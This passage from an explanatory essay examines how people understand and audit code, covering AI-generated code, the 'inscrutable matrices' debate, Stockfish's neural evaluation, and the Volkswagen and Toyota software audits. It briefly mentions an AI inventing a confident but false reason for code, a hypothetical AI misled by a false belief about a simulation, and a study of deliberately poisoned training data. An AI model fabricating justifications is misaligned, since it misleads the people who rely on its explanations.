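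She claims that both debts can now build up faster and are harder to notice, but not that either is new, since programmers have always copied code they didn't fully understand. The evidence for this is still mostly testimony. Tavantzis and colleagues, who include Storey, reviewed 76 sources, nearly all articles by working programmers and companies. The largest number appeared in the month after her first post on the subject. The review aimed to describe these accounts and did not estimate how common the problem is. There is no accepted way to measure cognitive debt, so nobody can yet say whether the software company that doubled its output has more of it than before.

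### A theory that nobody formed

Ginac (2026) argues in *Epistemological Debt* that generated code differs from the dead programs Naur described, whose teams had once held a theory and lost it. If a programmer accepts generated code without working through it, no person ever forms a theory of that code. Ginac cites Shen and Tamkin's trial as evidence.

He also describes a second problem, which is that people who do have a theory of a program can be left with an outdated one. In his invented example, an engineer designed the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Each payment carries an identifying number so that the service can recognise a repeated request and avoid charging the customer twice. Over six months, an AI model rewrites much of the surrounding code, and she approves every change. Customers then start to see double charges. She goes straight to the check she designed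 for repeated requests and finds it working. But one of the changes has moved the step that creates the number, so every new attempt gets a fresh number and looks like a new payment. Her theory still describes the program as it was before that change.

Ginac suggests that the two problems may make each other worse, because newcomers used to learn from colleagues who were still working things out for themselves. He offers no data for this and treats it as an open question, which researchers could answer only by assessing programmers' understanding repeatedly over time. He is firmer about the debt as a whole, predicting that organisations that rely heavily on AI will take longer to find the cause of an unfamiliar failure than similar organisations that rely on it less. Nobody has tested this prediction yet.

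Ginac's argument is weaker where he says that Naur's remedies no longer work. Naur advised starting afresh, and Ginac points out that an AI can now rewrite a dead program with little effort and without giving anyone a theory of it. That is true, but the bank's programmers can still solve the problem themselves, and they don't need an earlier theory to do so. They can also study the generated code, as new developers have done with abandoned open-source projects. Sankaranarayanan's results suggest that even having to explain code helps, though Ginac puts more trust in deriving it. He does show that a team can now produce code without forming a theory of it, so somebody has to decide that forming one is worth the time.

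### Osmani on trust without reading

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, used to advise people to review every line that an AI wrote. He withdraws that advice in *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026). He still wants every change to get some review and a person to answer for the decision to release it, but he argues that careful human reading is only one way to review a change, and not always the best. He says he isn't neutral, because he helps build a tool that writes code.

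Programmers already trust a great deal of code that they never read, such as the machine instructions that a compiler produces. Osmani says people can certify an older code generator because it reliably gives the same output for the same input, but an AI model doesn't. Trust therefore has to come from the checks around the model, including tests, automated reviews and watching how the program behaves in use. He expects each industry to stop reading most of its code line by line, at a speed that depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo failures that the checks miss.

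One policy won't suit a whole bank, because some mistakes are harder to undo than others. If an AI-written change puts a button in the wrong place on the bank's website, a programmer can restore the old page within minutes. If a change lets a payment through to a thief, the money may be gone. By Osmani's reasoning, the bank could sensibly leave the button's code unread and still insist that someone read the code that checks payments.

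In a piece that Willison quotes, Osmani and two colleagues call whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The bank's history supports this. People read the solicitors' exemption and the phone-number check when they wrote them, but did not notice the gap. A test of every pair of conditions would have caught it, provided somebody had decided what should happen to a payment that met both.

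Osmani's argument is about trust, and it resembles Durán and Formanek's case for simulations that nobody can check step by step. It offers much less to someone who needs to understand the code, as he partly acknowledges. He cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14 per cent of the classified review comments were about defects, and many of the others taught colleagues something or shared context. Automated checks may catch the defects, but the bank's programmers won't learn how their payment system works from a test that passes.

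According to Storey, some practitioners say this kind of understanding is often unnecessary, since managers have always had to trust their teams. But a manager could ask someone on the team to explain the code. If nobody on the team has read it, the manager has to rely on the model for an explanation.

### Whether the model holds the theory

Naur had people in mind, but he defined having a theory as being able to do certain things, so the four tests of understanding also apply to a model.

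Some models can predict what short programs will do. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave seven models the tasks that 50 computer science students had done in an earlier study. Each task was to give the exact output of a function of fewer than 15 lines for a given input. The best model was right 64 per cent of the time and the students 40 per cent, though five of the models scored below 16 per cent.

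The researchers also replaced the names in each function with misleading ones, which left its behaviour unchanged. The best model's score fell to 52 per cent, while the students' score fell only to 38. So this model seems to have relied more on names than the students did, which is a weakness if a name like `payee_is_new` is no longer accurate. All seven models came out between 2023 and 2025 and are much smaller than those that now write code at Anthropic and Google, so the scores understate what current models can do. A person or model that can run a program also doesn't need to predict its output.

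The evidence on explanation is less direct. Osmani reports that Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1 per cent of its automated reviewer's findings as incorrect. A finding is usually an explanation of how some code will go wrong, so this suggests the model can explain code well. But an engineer who hasn't read the code closely might not notice that a finding is mistaken.

Models clearly can change programs, since they wrote most of the changes at the company that He and colleagues studied and developers didn't have to undo more of them. After developers started to use AI, their output rose by about 44 per cent in collections of code created since 2022. In older collections it rose by 12 per cent, which could have been chance. One possible reason for the difference is that old code depends more on knowledge that nobody wrote down. The newer code also used more modern technology, and He and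 colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations.

A model is most likely to fail at justifying the code. During a session, it may have access to the request, the code and a long record of its own attempts, but a new session starts without any of these unless someone has saved them. One programmer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues says that the knowledge from a session is "simply gone", whereas some of what a departing engineer knew survives in notes and messages. Another warns that an AI that doesn't know the reason for a piece of code may invent one and sound sure of it.

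In Naur's terms, the end of each AI session is like the programming team breaking up. In a new session, the AI can read the code and build a workable theory of it far faster than a new team of people could, which weakens Naur's claim that reviving a program is slow and expensive. Neither the AI nor a new team can recover reasons that nobody recorded. But a company that saves its sessions may have a better record than most human programmers leave, because the requests, failed attempts and discussion are all in writing.

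If someone at the bank asks the model in a new session why the limit is 9,000, it might answer that the figure is just below a common threshold for reporting large payments. That reason is sensible, but it may have played no part when the earlier session wrote the rule. If the bank kept the record of that session, a programmer can check it for the reason. If the record contains only the request and the two lines of code, she would do better to find out how many payments the staff can review in a day and choose a limit herself.

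## Whether a hand-built system of equal ability would be clearer than a trained one

The bank's two-line rule is easier to read than its eleven-weight classifier, but it does less. For instance, it ignores how many payments the customer has made that day. To find out whether training itself makes a system hard to understand, the bank would have to compare its classifier with a hand-written program that catches fraud equally well. Nobody has written a program by hand that matches a large language model, so people have had to argue about what one would look like.

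### The dispute about inscrutable matrices

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, blames the "giant inscrutable matrices" inside modern AI. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, like the first two rows of the bank's classifier, and a large model contains many tables with thousands of rows and columns. People who make this complaint often add that researchers should build AI out of something easier to read. Yudkowsky doesn't think safe AI is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work reliably in practice, and says that people who had it could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

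A blogger who writes as 1a3orn replied in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that a substantially clearer alternative probably doesn't exist. The argument has three premises:

- A generally intelligent system probably has to consist of a huge number of simple, similar units connected to one another.
- Of the systems of this kind that people know to be possible, those that run on matrix arithmetic are the easiest to read.
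- Most of the remaining difficulty comes from what the system has to know, and any other system that knew as much would share it.

To support the first premise, 1a3orn points out that animals became clever by growing more brain cells or packing them more tightly, even though large heads make human childbirth dangerous. Programmers also spent decades writing special systems to recognise images and translate languages, and within a few years, networks that a student could put together outperformed those systems. 1a3orn admits that this isn't proof. One reader objected that evolution works by small changes, so it may never reach a design that someone has to plan in advance. The programmers' failure is better evidence, but it only shows that such systems are hard to write, and they might still be easy to read.

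The second premise is easier to accept. A computer multiplies matrices in a fixed order, and a researcher can read any of the numbers at any moment. Brain cells, by contrast, fire at irregular times, and in a machine built from physical artificial neurons, even measuring the strength of a connection might take a lot of work.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. People write about things that exist, could exist, or could never exist. 1a3orn argues that any system that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 must therefore contain an understanding of the whole world, whatever its parts are made of.

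Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, had already argued that such knowledge can't be stated briefly. A player who follows three rules will never lose at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. But nobody knows a short set of rules for judging a position in Go. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are about 10^1600 reasonably likely games of Go, so a rule that eliminated half of them would still leave about 10^1599.7. Everyday knowledge can't be reduced to a few rules either. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones, and nobody could work these facts out from a general principle.

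They conclude that a system with human abilities would be hard or impossible to compress into a small size. This seems right, but such a system could still be readable. An encyclopaedia can't be reduced to a few rules either, but people can still look up a topic in it.

### Whether a huge program could still be easy to search

One of 1a3orn's readers imagined an enormous team of skilled programmers writing a chatbot by hand. When someone asks it to play chess, it runs a chess engine. It has a package for algebra, and a syllable counter and rhyme checker for poetry. Its giant list of facts includes the statement that penguins live in Antarctica. If a programmer changes that entry to Canada, penguins start appearing in the chatbot's poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica.

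Nobody could read all of this program, but a programmer could find out why it classified two words as rhyming by reading the rhyme checker. This example shows that 1a3orn's third premise conflates how much knowledge a system contains with how easily a person can find a particular piece of it.

The hand-written program might also have far fewer parts. GPT-3, an earlier language model, has 175 billion weights, and reading them at one per second would take about 5,500 years. A program as long as Google's two-billion-line codebase would take 63 years at one line per second. Nobody knows whether two billion lines would be enough, and a line of code usually does more than a weight, so the ratio of about 90 to 1 only illustrates how large the difference could be. Both are far too long for one person to read, and parts of the shorter system could still interact in ways nobody had noticed, as XCON's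 6,200 rules did.

The imagined chatbot is least convincing on tasks for which nobody can state the rules. A rhyme checker is easy to write, but passing it doesn't make a poem good. In the discussion of Wentworth's argument about labels, a researcher cited the Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering program and an epidemic simulator as large, readable models, to show that size need not prevent understanding. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, accepted that readable models can be useful but thought any model simple enough to interpret would be too simple for an AI with general, human-level abilities. He also wrote that a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than a small, readable one for handwritten characters. He asked how anyone would find English labels for a great mathematician's hunches or for what went through Martin Luther King's mind as he wrote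 a speech. MYCIN's developers had a similar problem when physicians couldn't explain rules they followed every day.

Other readers thought that trained matrices were harder to understand than 1a3orn had suggested. One agreed that clearer alternatives would probably fail but described trained models as "weird and cursed". These models often store more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. This untidiness comes from how training packs information into a network rather than from the world the information describes. 1a3orn conceded that the post had understated the difficulties.

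Another reader saw a contradiction, because researchers who interpret networks hope to translate the weights into a readable program. If they can, a readable program of equal ability exists, and people could in principle have written it directly. 1a3orn answered that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, it seems possible to convert many networks into exactly equivalent decision trees, though the trees may be enormous. Searching for such a tree from scratch might take far too long to be practical. But a third reader pointed out that people had written programs of roughly this kind by hand to judge chess positions, and that these had worked quite well until networks replaced them.

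### Stockfish before and after its network

Stockfish, a free chess program stronger than any human player, chooses a move by examining millions of possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. This scoring is called evaluation. Stockfish first used a hand-written evaluation and later a trained one, and both did the same job within the same search.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the old evaluation as a function of chess concepts that experts had crafted by hand. A much simplified, invented version might be:

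score = 100 × (pawns ahead) + 25 × (rooks on open files) − 15 × (isolated pawns)

An isolated pawn has no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file, which makes it weak because other pawns can't defend it. If White is one pawn ahead but has one isolated pawn, the score is 85, and anyone can explain it from those two facts.

The numbers are harder to justify. The team tested and tuned the evaluation with Fishtest, which uses volunteers' computers to play thousands of games between slightly different versions. A person might have decided to penalise isolated pawns, but the penalty might be 15 rather than 14 only because the version with 15 won more games. People chose the old evaluation's concepts, as the bank's programmer chose to check whether a payee was new, but an automatic procedure set many of its numbers, as one did for the bank's classifier.

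On 6 August 2020 the team added a small neural network as an optional replacement. Its input is little more than the positions of the pieces and does not include which pawns are isolated. The team trained it on millions of positions, each scored by a moderately deep search. Stockfish presumably did much of this searching with the old evaluation, in which case some of the experts' chess knowledge passed into the network indirectly.

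In one test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. With half a point for a draw, it took 63.04 per cent of the points. Chess players convert such a share into a difference in Elo rating:

difference = 400 × log10(0.6304 ÷ 0.3696) ≈ 93 points

Stockfish gained about 80 points a year on average over the five years to 2021, including this jump. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version made the jump while examining only about half as many positions per second. It must therefore have evaluated each position much better.

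The old evaluation disappeared in stages:

| Date | Change | Effect on strength |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2020 | Team adds the network as an option | About 90 points in tests |
| Later in August 2020 | Network judges positions with fairly even material, old evaluation judges the rest | About 20 points more |
| 2 September 2020 | Team releases Stockfish 12 | About 130 points above Stockfish 11 |
| August 2023 | Team deletes the old evaluation from the code | It was by then about 250 points weaker |
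| February 2024 | Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it | Up to 27 points above Stockfish 16 |

The Chessprogramming wiki records the mixed stage. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, by Doggers, gives the estimate for version 12, and *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow* reproduces the 250-point figure from the project's own documentation. A version rated 250 Elo points higher scores about 81 per cent against the weaker one. Part of that gap is probably due to differences in effort, since the developers had been improving the networks for three years and had less reason to work on the old evaluation.

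When the team removed the old code, it also gave up the ready-made explanations. The network might also score the invented position at 85, but the score would not come with an entry for the isolated pawn. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) trained small models, called probes, to detect familiar chess concepts in the network's internal numbers, and explained some of the main differences between its scores and those of the old evaluation. But a network may contain a concept without relying on it much. Pálsson reports in his thesis, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta* (2024), that how well a probe finds a concept is only moderately correlated with how important the concept is.

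The evaluation became much harder to explain in August 2020, although chess itself had not become more complicated. This counts against 1a3orn's claim that the difficulty comes from the subject matter and not from the matrices. But the new evaluation was also stronger, and 1a3orn could reply that the extra strength comes from exactly the details that nobody can turn into neat concepts. The developers had worked on the old evaluation for years and never made it as strong as the network, even though chess has exact rules and they had an easy, reliable way to test every new idea. Programmers who tried to write a language model by hand would have neither advantage.

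Dean Ball concludes more generally, in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, that there may be a trade-off between how powerful a network is and how well people can interpret it. He quotes the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who thinks training succeeds because it can use any process that happens to work, including processes whose results nobody can predict without carrying out every step. If people allowed only processes they understood, they would probably lose most of that power.

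Stockfish's later history suggests that the trade-off isn't simple. In 2026 the developers put some human concepts back. Stockfish 18 gives the network direct information about which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19, released that September, adds information about pairs of pawns. The releases gained up to 46 and 44 points over their predecessors, though other improvements contributed. Human-chosen concepts can evidently help a network, but training still determines how much weight each one gets, so a reader knows what some of the inputs mean without knowing how the network combines them.

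### What a readable alternative was meant to be

In August 2025 Byrnes asked what people who complain about inscrutable matrices had ever wanted instead. He was puzzled by a 2022 tweet in which Yudkowsky complained about billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers. Byrnes used the example that tyres are usually black. If programmers write every such fact into the source code, along with the exceptions for other colours and for mud, the code will be so long that it is inscrutable too. If the code instead learns such facts, the learning method may well be short and clear. But GPT-3 also came from a short, clear learning method, and Yudkowsky plainly counted it as inscrutable.

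Byrnes doubted that matrices themselves made GPT-3 hard to understand. He imagined replacing its weights with 175 billion arrows in an unlabelled diagram, where a typical arrow would connect node 484280985 to node 687664334 with weight 0.034. He also doubted that a much smaller network could match GPT-3's ability. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a system with 175,000 numbers would have fewer than nine for each word and everything associated with it.

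Some respondents had hoped for a learning method that would produce readable systems. Such a system might store each concept as a separate record in a known format, and use one known procedure to update its beliefs and another to choose its actions. There could still be a billion concepts, but a researcher would know where to find each one and how the rest of the system used it. The parts would have agreed meanings, which the two sums in the bank's classifier lack. But nobody has found a method that produces such systems and learns as well as the methods behind today's language models.

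Others would accept a system whose knowledge people could not read, provided that they could read its goals. According to one commenter, this was close to Yudkowsky's original plan. A small team would first work out the mathematics of a program that improves itself, then write its goals by hand and prove that every improvement would preserve them. People would know the final version's goals, even though nobody might understand how it worked.

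The problem with this answer is that a goal has to refer to things in the world. The bank could give a system the readable goal of stopping fraud, but if the system learned what fraud is from wrongly labelled payments, it would pursue the wrong thing. False beliefs can cause similar trouble. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which comes to believe that it lives in a simulation whose operators will make real paperclips if it does some strange task. Nobody could predict its behaviour from its goal without knowing about that belief. Current language models also lack the separation between goals and knowledge that this answer requires, because the same weights hold their knowledge and shape their choices.

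A third group wanted to limit how people build AI, so that they could prove the result safe. Programmers can easily write a program that is certain to stop, but may find it impossible to tell whether an arbitrary program from the internet will. One commenter gave the Collatz problem as an example of how quickly simple rules become hard to analyse. The rule is to halve a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise to triple it and add one, then repeat. Starting from 6, the numbers are 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. At the time of the discussion, mathematicians had not proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1. The commenter advised using only methods that never produce a program containing such a problem.

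Another reader pointed out that people have checked that the Collatz rule reaches 1 from every starting number up to 2^71, so a program that starts only from 64-bit numbers can rely on that result. A proof about a real machine can therefore be easier than a proof about all numbers. The larger problem is finding restricted methods that still produce a capable AI, and then defining "safe" precisely enough that someone can prove the AI is safe.

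None of the three answers requires a program that people can read from end to end. Someone who holds any of them could accept 1a3orn's point that a capable system's knowledge will be vast and untidy, and still think that today's networks are needlessly obscure. A readable system might be worth having even if it were less able. One commenter argued that people should agree to use the worse method if it probably won't kill everyone and the better one probably will.

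### Whether people understand the learning process

Byrnes's remark about GPT-3 suggests that the code that trains a network may already be a readable description of it. Lillicrap and Kording defend this view. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and university teachers explain those lines to students, who come to understand them. But Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how the millions of weights produced by training let a network tell a cat from a dog.

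They also think that the training code is more useful to know. Someone who has only a finished network can use it for the task it already does, but someone who knows the network's learning rule, objective and layout can change them and build something new. Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding test for understanding the finished network: if researchers had a good language for describing what it does, they could use that language to write a powerful network directly, without training. By this standard, a hand-built system of equal ability would be the best proof that people understood the trained one. Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether anyone will ever pass the test.

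But someone can understand every line of the training code without understanding what happens when it runs, as Minsky's square-root program showed. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that training is a far harder case. Researchers have the code, the data and every intermediate weight, yet they can't reliably predict how a training run will go. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity and trace it to three features of training.

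The first is sensitivity to the starting point. Stein and Raidl illustrate the idea with a rule that biologists use for the size of an animal population, where x lies between 0 and 1:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

A population that starts at 0.51 reaches about 0.53 after ten steps, while one that starts at 0.52 reaches about 0.996. In a network, the range from which the program draws its random starting weights usually matters more than their exact values. In one experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues, a network learned with one range and failed to learn at all with another. In work by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, the choice of range changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points.

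Training also involves feedback. In the bank's classifier, the best direction to move each weight depends on the other ten, so it may change once the program has moved all eleven. No weight's history can be explained separately from the others, and for networks of realistic size, researchers have no manageable formula that predicts the final weights. They have to run the training and observe it, then draw statistical conclusions from repeated experiments, some of which other researchers have failed to reproduce.

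The last feature is sensitivity to the training data, including their order. A network trained on simple shapes before complicated ones can turn out differently from one trained only on the complicated ones. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered a single training picture too slightly for a person to notice, and the resulting network gave different answers on 16 of 30 test pictures. They designed the alteration to have this effect, so it is weak evidence of what an accidental blemish would do, but nobody could have predicted the result by looking at the pictures.

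Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be impossible to remove, because a method without these features would no longer learn in the same way. Their evidence supports only a weaker claim, because researchers have already made one part of training more predictable without changing how it works. The better choice of starting weights in He's experiment came from a mathematical analysis of how signals grow or shrink as they pass through the layers.

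Stein and Raidl suggest that researchers may do better with coarser descriptions. Biologists can't predict which fox will catch which rabbit, but they have equations for how the numbers of foxes and rabbits rise and fall. Stein and Raidl hope for something similar in machine learning. With such a theory, the bank might be able to predict how quickly its classifier's errors will fall during training without knowing which of the eleven weights will end up negative.

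## What reading and auditing code can establish

Nobody has to understand a whole program to find out something definite about it. An audit is an examination of a finished system, by reading, tools or tests, to answer a stated question. The invented bank might ask an auditor about the presence of something, the cause of something or the absence of something:

- Does the code contain an exemption for solicitors?
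- Why did the bank let a particular payment through to the crooked solicitor?
- Is the code free of ways for a payment to skip a check that should apply to it?

One search may settle the question about presence, because an auditor who finds the exemption can show others the line without reading the rest of the program. The question about cause also concerns a single case, but the auditor needs evidence of what happened that day, such as a log, and has to rule out other explanations. To answer the question about absence, the auditor has to consider the whole program under every combination of circumstances, because a single bad combination makes the answer no.

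Even a very good auditor is unlikely to find everything. Suppose the code contains 50 faults and the auditor has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others:

chance of finding all 50 = 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

The auditor would find about 45 of the 50 faults, which makes the audit well worth paying for, but would almost certainly miss some. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all 50, the auditor would need a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one.

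Auditors can easily establish that some things are absent from a program. If payments can leave the bank only through one command, a search will list every place where that command appears. Faults are harder to rule out when every line looks right, as with the gap between the solicitors' exemption and the phone-number check. A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out such a fault, but only if someone has stated exactly what the program should do.

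### What reviewers find

Programmers do most of their critical reading when they review one another's changes. In the Microsoft study that Osmani cites, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments into categories. Among the programmers, 44 per cent said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing code, but only 78 of the comments, or 14 per cent, concerned defects. Of those, 65 pointed out logic errors, such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement, and five concerned security. Another 165 comments suggested improvements, such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines.

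The 14 per cent figure is the share of review comments that concern defects, not the share of defects that reviewers catch. If a change contains one defect, and the reviewer points it out and also makes six remarks about names and layout, then only one comment in seven, or 14 per cent, concerns a defect, even though the reviewer has missed nothing. To calculate the share of defects caught, researchers would need to know how many defects the changes contained.

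The interviews give a better reason to doubt that review finds the serious problems. Many of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said their main difficulty was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. In the survey, 91 per cent of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82 per cent said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. One senior developer had often seen colleagues comment on formatting and miss security problems. A reviewer therefore seems to need some of what Naur called the theory of the program. A stranger who read every line of the bank's payment checks might notice a misleading name but would probably miss the gap.

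Anthropic has published a figure closer to a success rate, because it starts from bugs known to have existed. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the website where people use its models, and estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users.

All of these bugs had already got past the company's engineers and whatever checks it had, so the automated reviewer is estimated to catch about a third of what everyone else missed. It might catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. But it would have missed about two thirds of these, and the count leaves out any bug that has not yet caused an incident. Osmani guesses that so many escape because code that fails in use often looks fine when a reviewer sees only the changed lines. Cloudflare's outage fits this explanation, since the change to the database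 permissions worked as intended and the faulty assumption was in another program.

According to Osmani, the share of Anthropic's changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent after the company introduced its automated reviewer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 conversations from 300 open-source projects. The projects adopted 56.5 per cent of the code that people suggested but only 16.6 per cent of the code that AI agents suggested. This is weak evidence about the reviewers that companies use now, because busy programmers may ignore correct suggestions and the data end in November 2025.

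Zhong and colleagues also found that more than 95 per cent of the AI agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked what a change was for, discussed tests and explained how things worked. Asking what a change is for can uncover faults that can't be seen in the code. If a reviewer at the bank had asked whether the new phone-number check should apply to solicitors, the author would have had to look at the exemption.

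Reading and auditing code can't help with a change that nobody looks at. However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of accepted AI-written changes on GitHub that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about one in seven by early 2026.

### Volkswagen's "acoustic condition"

Auditors do much better when they know what they are looking for. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. In these tests, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Because the pattern is public, a manufacturer can write software that recognises it.

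*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains how Volkswagen's software did this. Bosch had made the engine computer and, as far as the researchers could tell, had written all of its software, which carmakers then adjusted by setting certain numbers. The researchers had no source code, so they read the machine instructions, many of which came from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. They also used Bosch's technical documents, which car enthusiasts trade online.

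The documents described a signal called the "customer-specific acoustic condition". The customer was Volkswagen, and the name suggests that the signal had something to do with engine noise. In fact it switched the engine between one group of settings for tests and another for the road:

1. When the engine starts, the software turns the condition on if the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil are within wide limits. The engine then uses its test settings.
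2. As the car moves, the software compares the distance covered with the time elapsed. It stores up to seven pairs of curves, and each pair gives the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered by that time in a particular test.
3. Once the car has strayed outside every pair of curves, it can't be taking any of those tests. The software turns the condition off, and the engine changes to its road settings.

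For example, if a pair of curves allows a distance of two to three kilometres after five minutes, a car that has covered four kilometres can't be taking that test. When using the road settings, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Contag and colleagues then wrote a tool, CurveDiff, that searches for this logic in machine instructions, which no longer contain names. It looks for code that evaluates two different curves at the same time value and then checks that the distance lies between the two results. They ran it on 926 versions of the engine software and found the logic in 406, spanning eight years.

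Finding the logic didn't prove that a car used it. In six versions for a pickup truck, the logic was present but deactivated. The researchers therefore checked its effect on the system that sends exhaust gas back through the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides. The logic could affect this system in at least 268 versions, and it changed the settings in 247 of those.

CurveDiff's results also don't show that the other 520 versions are free of defeat devices, as work on the Fiat 500X by Contag and colleagues illustrates. They found no trace of Volkswagen's logic in that car's software. But when they read the documents for its engine computer, they found two blocks of logic for cleaning the catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides, one labelled for official tests and the other for "real driving". The software cleans the catalyst less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine starts, when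 the standard European test is already over. Contag and colleagues call this a defeat device, though Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesel cars had any mechanism for detecting a test. CurveDiff, which looks for curves, could not have found it because a timer doesn't need them.

People who write code to cheat can also change it to make the cheating harder for an auditor to catch. In December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen, four new versions of the software added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has no reason to turn when the car is being tested on rollers.

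### Two audits of Toyota's throttle

An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota used sensors, software and a motor in place of the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, which controls the engine's power. American drivers reported that various Toyotas had sped up by themselves, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked NASA to investigate whether the electronics could be responsible.

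NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) took about nine months. NASA's engineers had the source code for the 2005 Camry, more than 280,000 lines. They ran three tools that search for common programming faults, used another program to explore the possible orders of events, and built working models of the most important functions. They also tested six cars the regulator had obtained from owners who had complained.

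The engineers found no path through the software that would open the throttle wide without the driver's action and leave no error code. They noticed that complaints rose after publicity about the problem. They concluded that the electronics were unlikely to have caused the large throttle openings drivers described, but added that their failure to find proof "does not mean it could not occur".

The U.S. Department of Transportation put the result more simply, announcing that NASA and the regulator had identified no electronic cause of dangerous incidents. It also said the regulator was considering rules to make brakes override the accelerator and to require event recorders in all passenger vehicles. Both measures would be useful even if the software had a fault that NASA missed. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a group critical of the investigation, complained that the regulator had made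 it extremely difficult for outside experts to see how NASA had reached its conclusions.

In 2013 another engineer, Michael Barr, gave a jury a very different account as an expert for people suing Toyota over a crash. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony, sets out his findings. He and a team of engineers had started from NASA's review and worked on the code in a secure room in Maryland. The table's entries about what NASA did not have, or had been told, come from Barr's account.

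| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About nine months for the whole investigation | About 18 months with the code |
| Code of the chip that monitors the main processor | Did not have it | Reviewed it |
| Hardware protection against flipped bits in the main processor's memory | Was told it existed | Found none |
| Use of the stack, a working area of memory that must not overflow | Was told 41 per cent | Calculated at least 94 per cent |
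| Conclusion about the software | Unlikely cause of large throttle openings | Could cause unintended acceleration, and probably did in this crash |

Barr's explanation depends on how Toyota had divided the software into 24 tasks, small programs that were all meant to run continuously. One of them, which the slides call Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle. It also contained all five of the car's fail-safe modes and most of the error codes. If a corrupted bit in memory stopped Task X, another task would keep powering the throttle motor according to the last command, and the safeguards that should have reacted would have stopped too. In one vehicle test, after Task X had stopped (presumably because the testers had stopped it), a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles per hour accelerated past 90, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds.

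Barr couldn't test everything either. Each of the 24 tasks can be running or stopped, which makes 2^24 (about 16.8 million) combinations, and the effect of each may depend on the car's speed and what the driver does next. He argued that Toyota should have made the computer restart whenever an important task stopped. Engineers would then have had to show only that this safeguard worked, which is much easier than showing that no task could stop.

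The two audits conflict less than their conclusions suggest. NASA thought the electronics might cause unintended acceleration in two ways, one of which was an undetected malfunction of the main processor, and Barr claimed to have found how that malfunction could happen. But the audits contradict each other on one fact. NASA wrote that the software protected the throttle variables by keeping several copies of each, while Barr said that the most important one, the throttle's target angle, had no second copy. Anyone with the code could settle this quickly, but Barr's team saw it under confidentiality agreements, so the public cannot check.

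The evidence about the crash itself was weaker. Barr admitted that he could not identify the responsible defect with complete certainty, because restarting the car erases the traces. NASA had also noted that the car could not record the state of its software before an incident. Barr therefore argued by elimination. Inspectors had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and a witness described the driver using the brakes. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), the plaintiffs' lawyer also pointed to skid marks. Toyota settled the case before the jury could decide whether to punish the company.

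Barr was an expert for one side, and his slides were meant to persuade a jury. Even so, they make a strong case that the software could fail dangerously, and a reasonable but less certain case that it did so in this crash. They don't show how many of the 3,054 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas had the same cause. If Barr is right about what NASA was told, NASA's failure to find a fault was weaker evidence against one than it appeared in 2011, because its engineers had relied on protections that didn't exist.

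### Flaws that earlier readers missed

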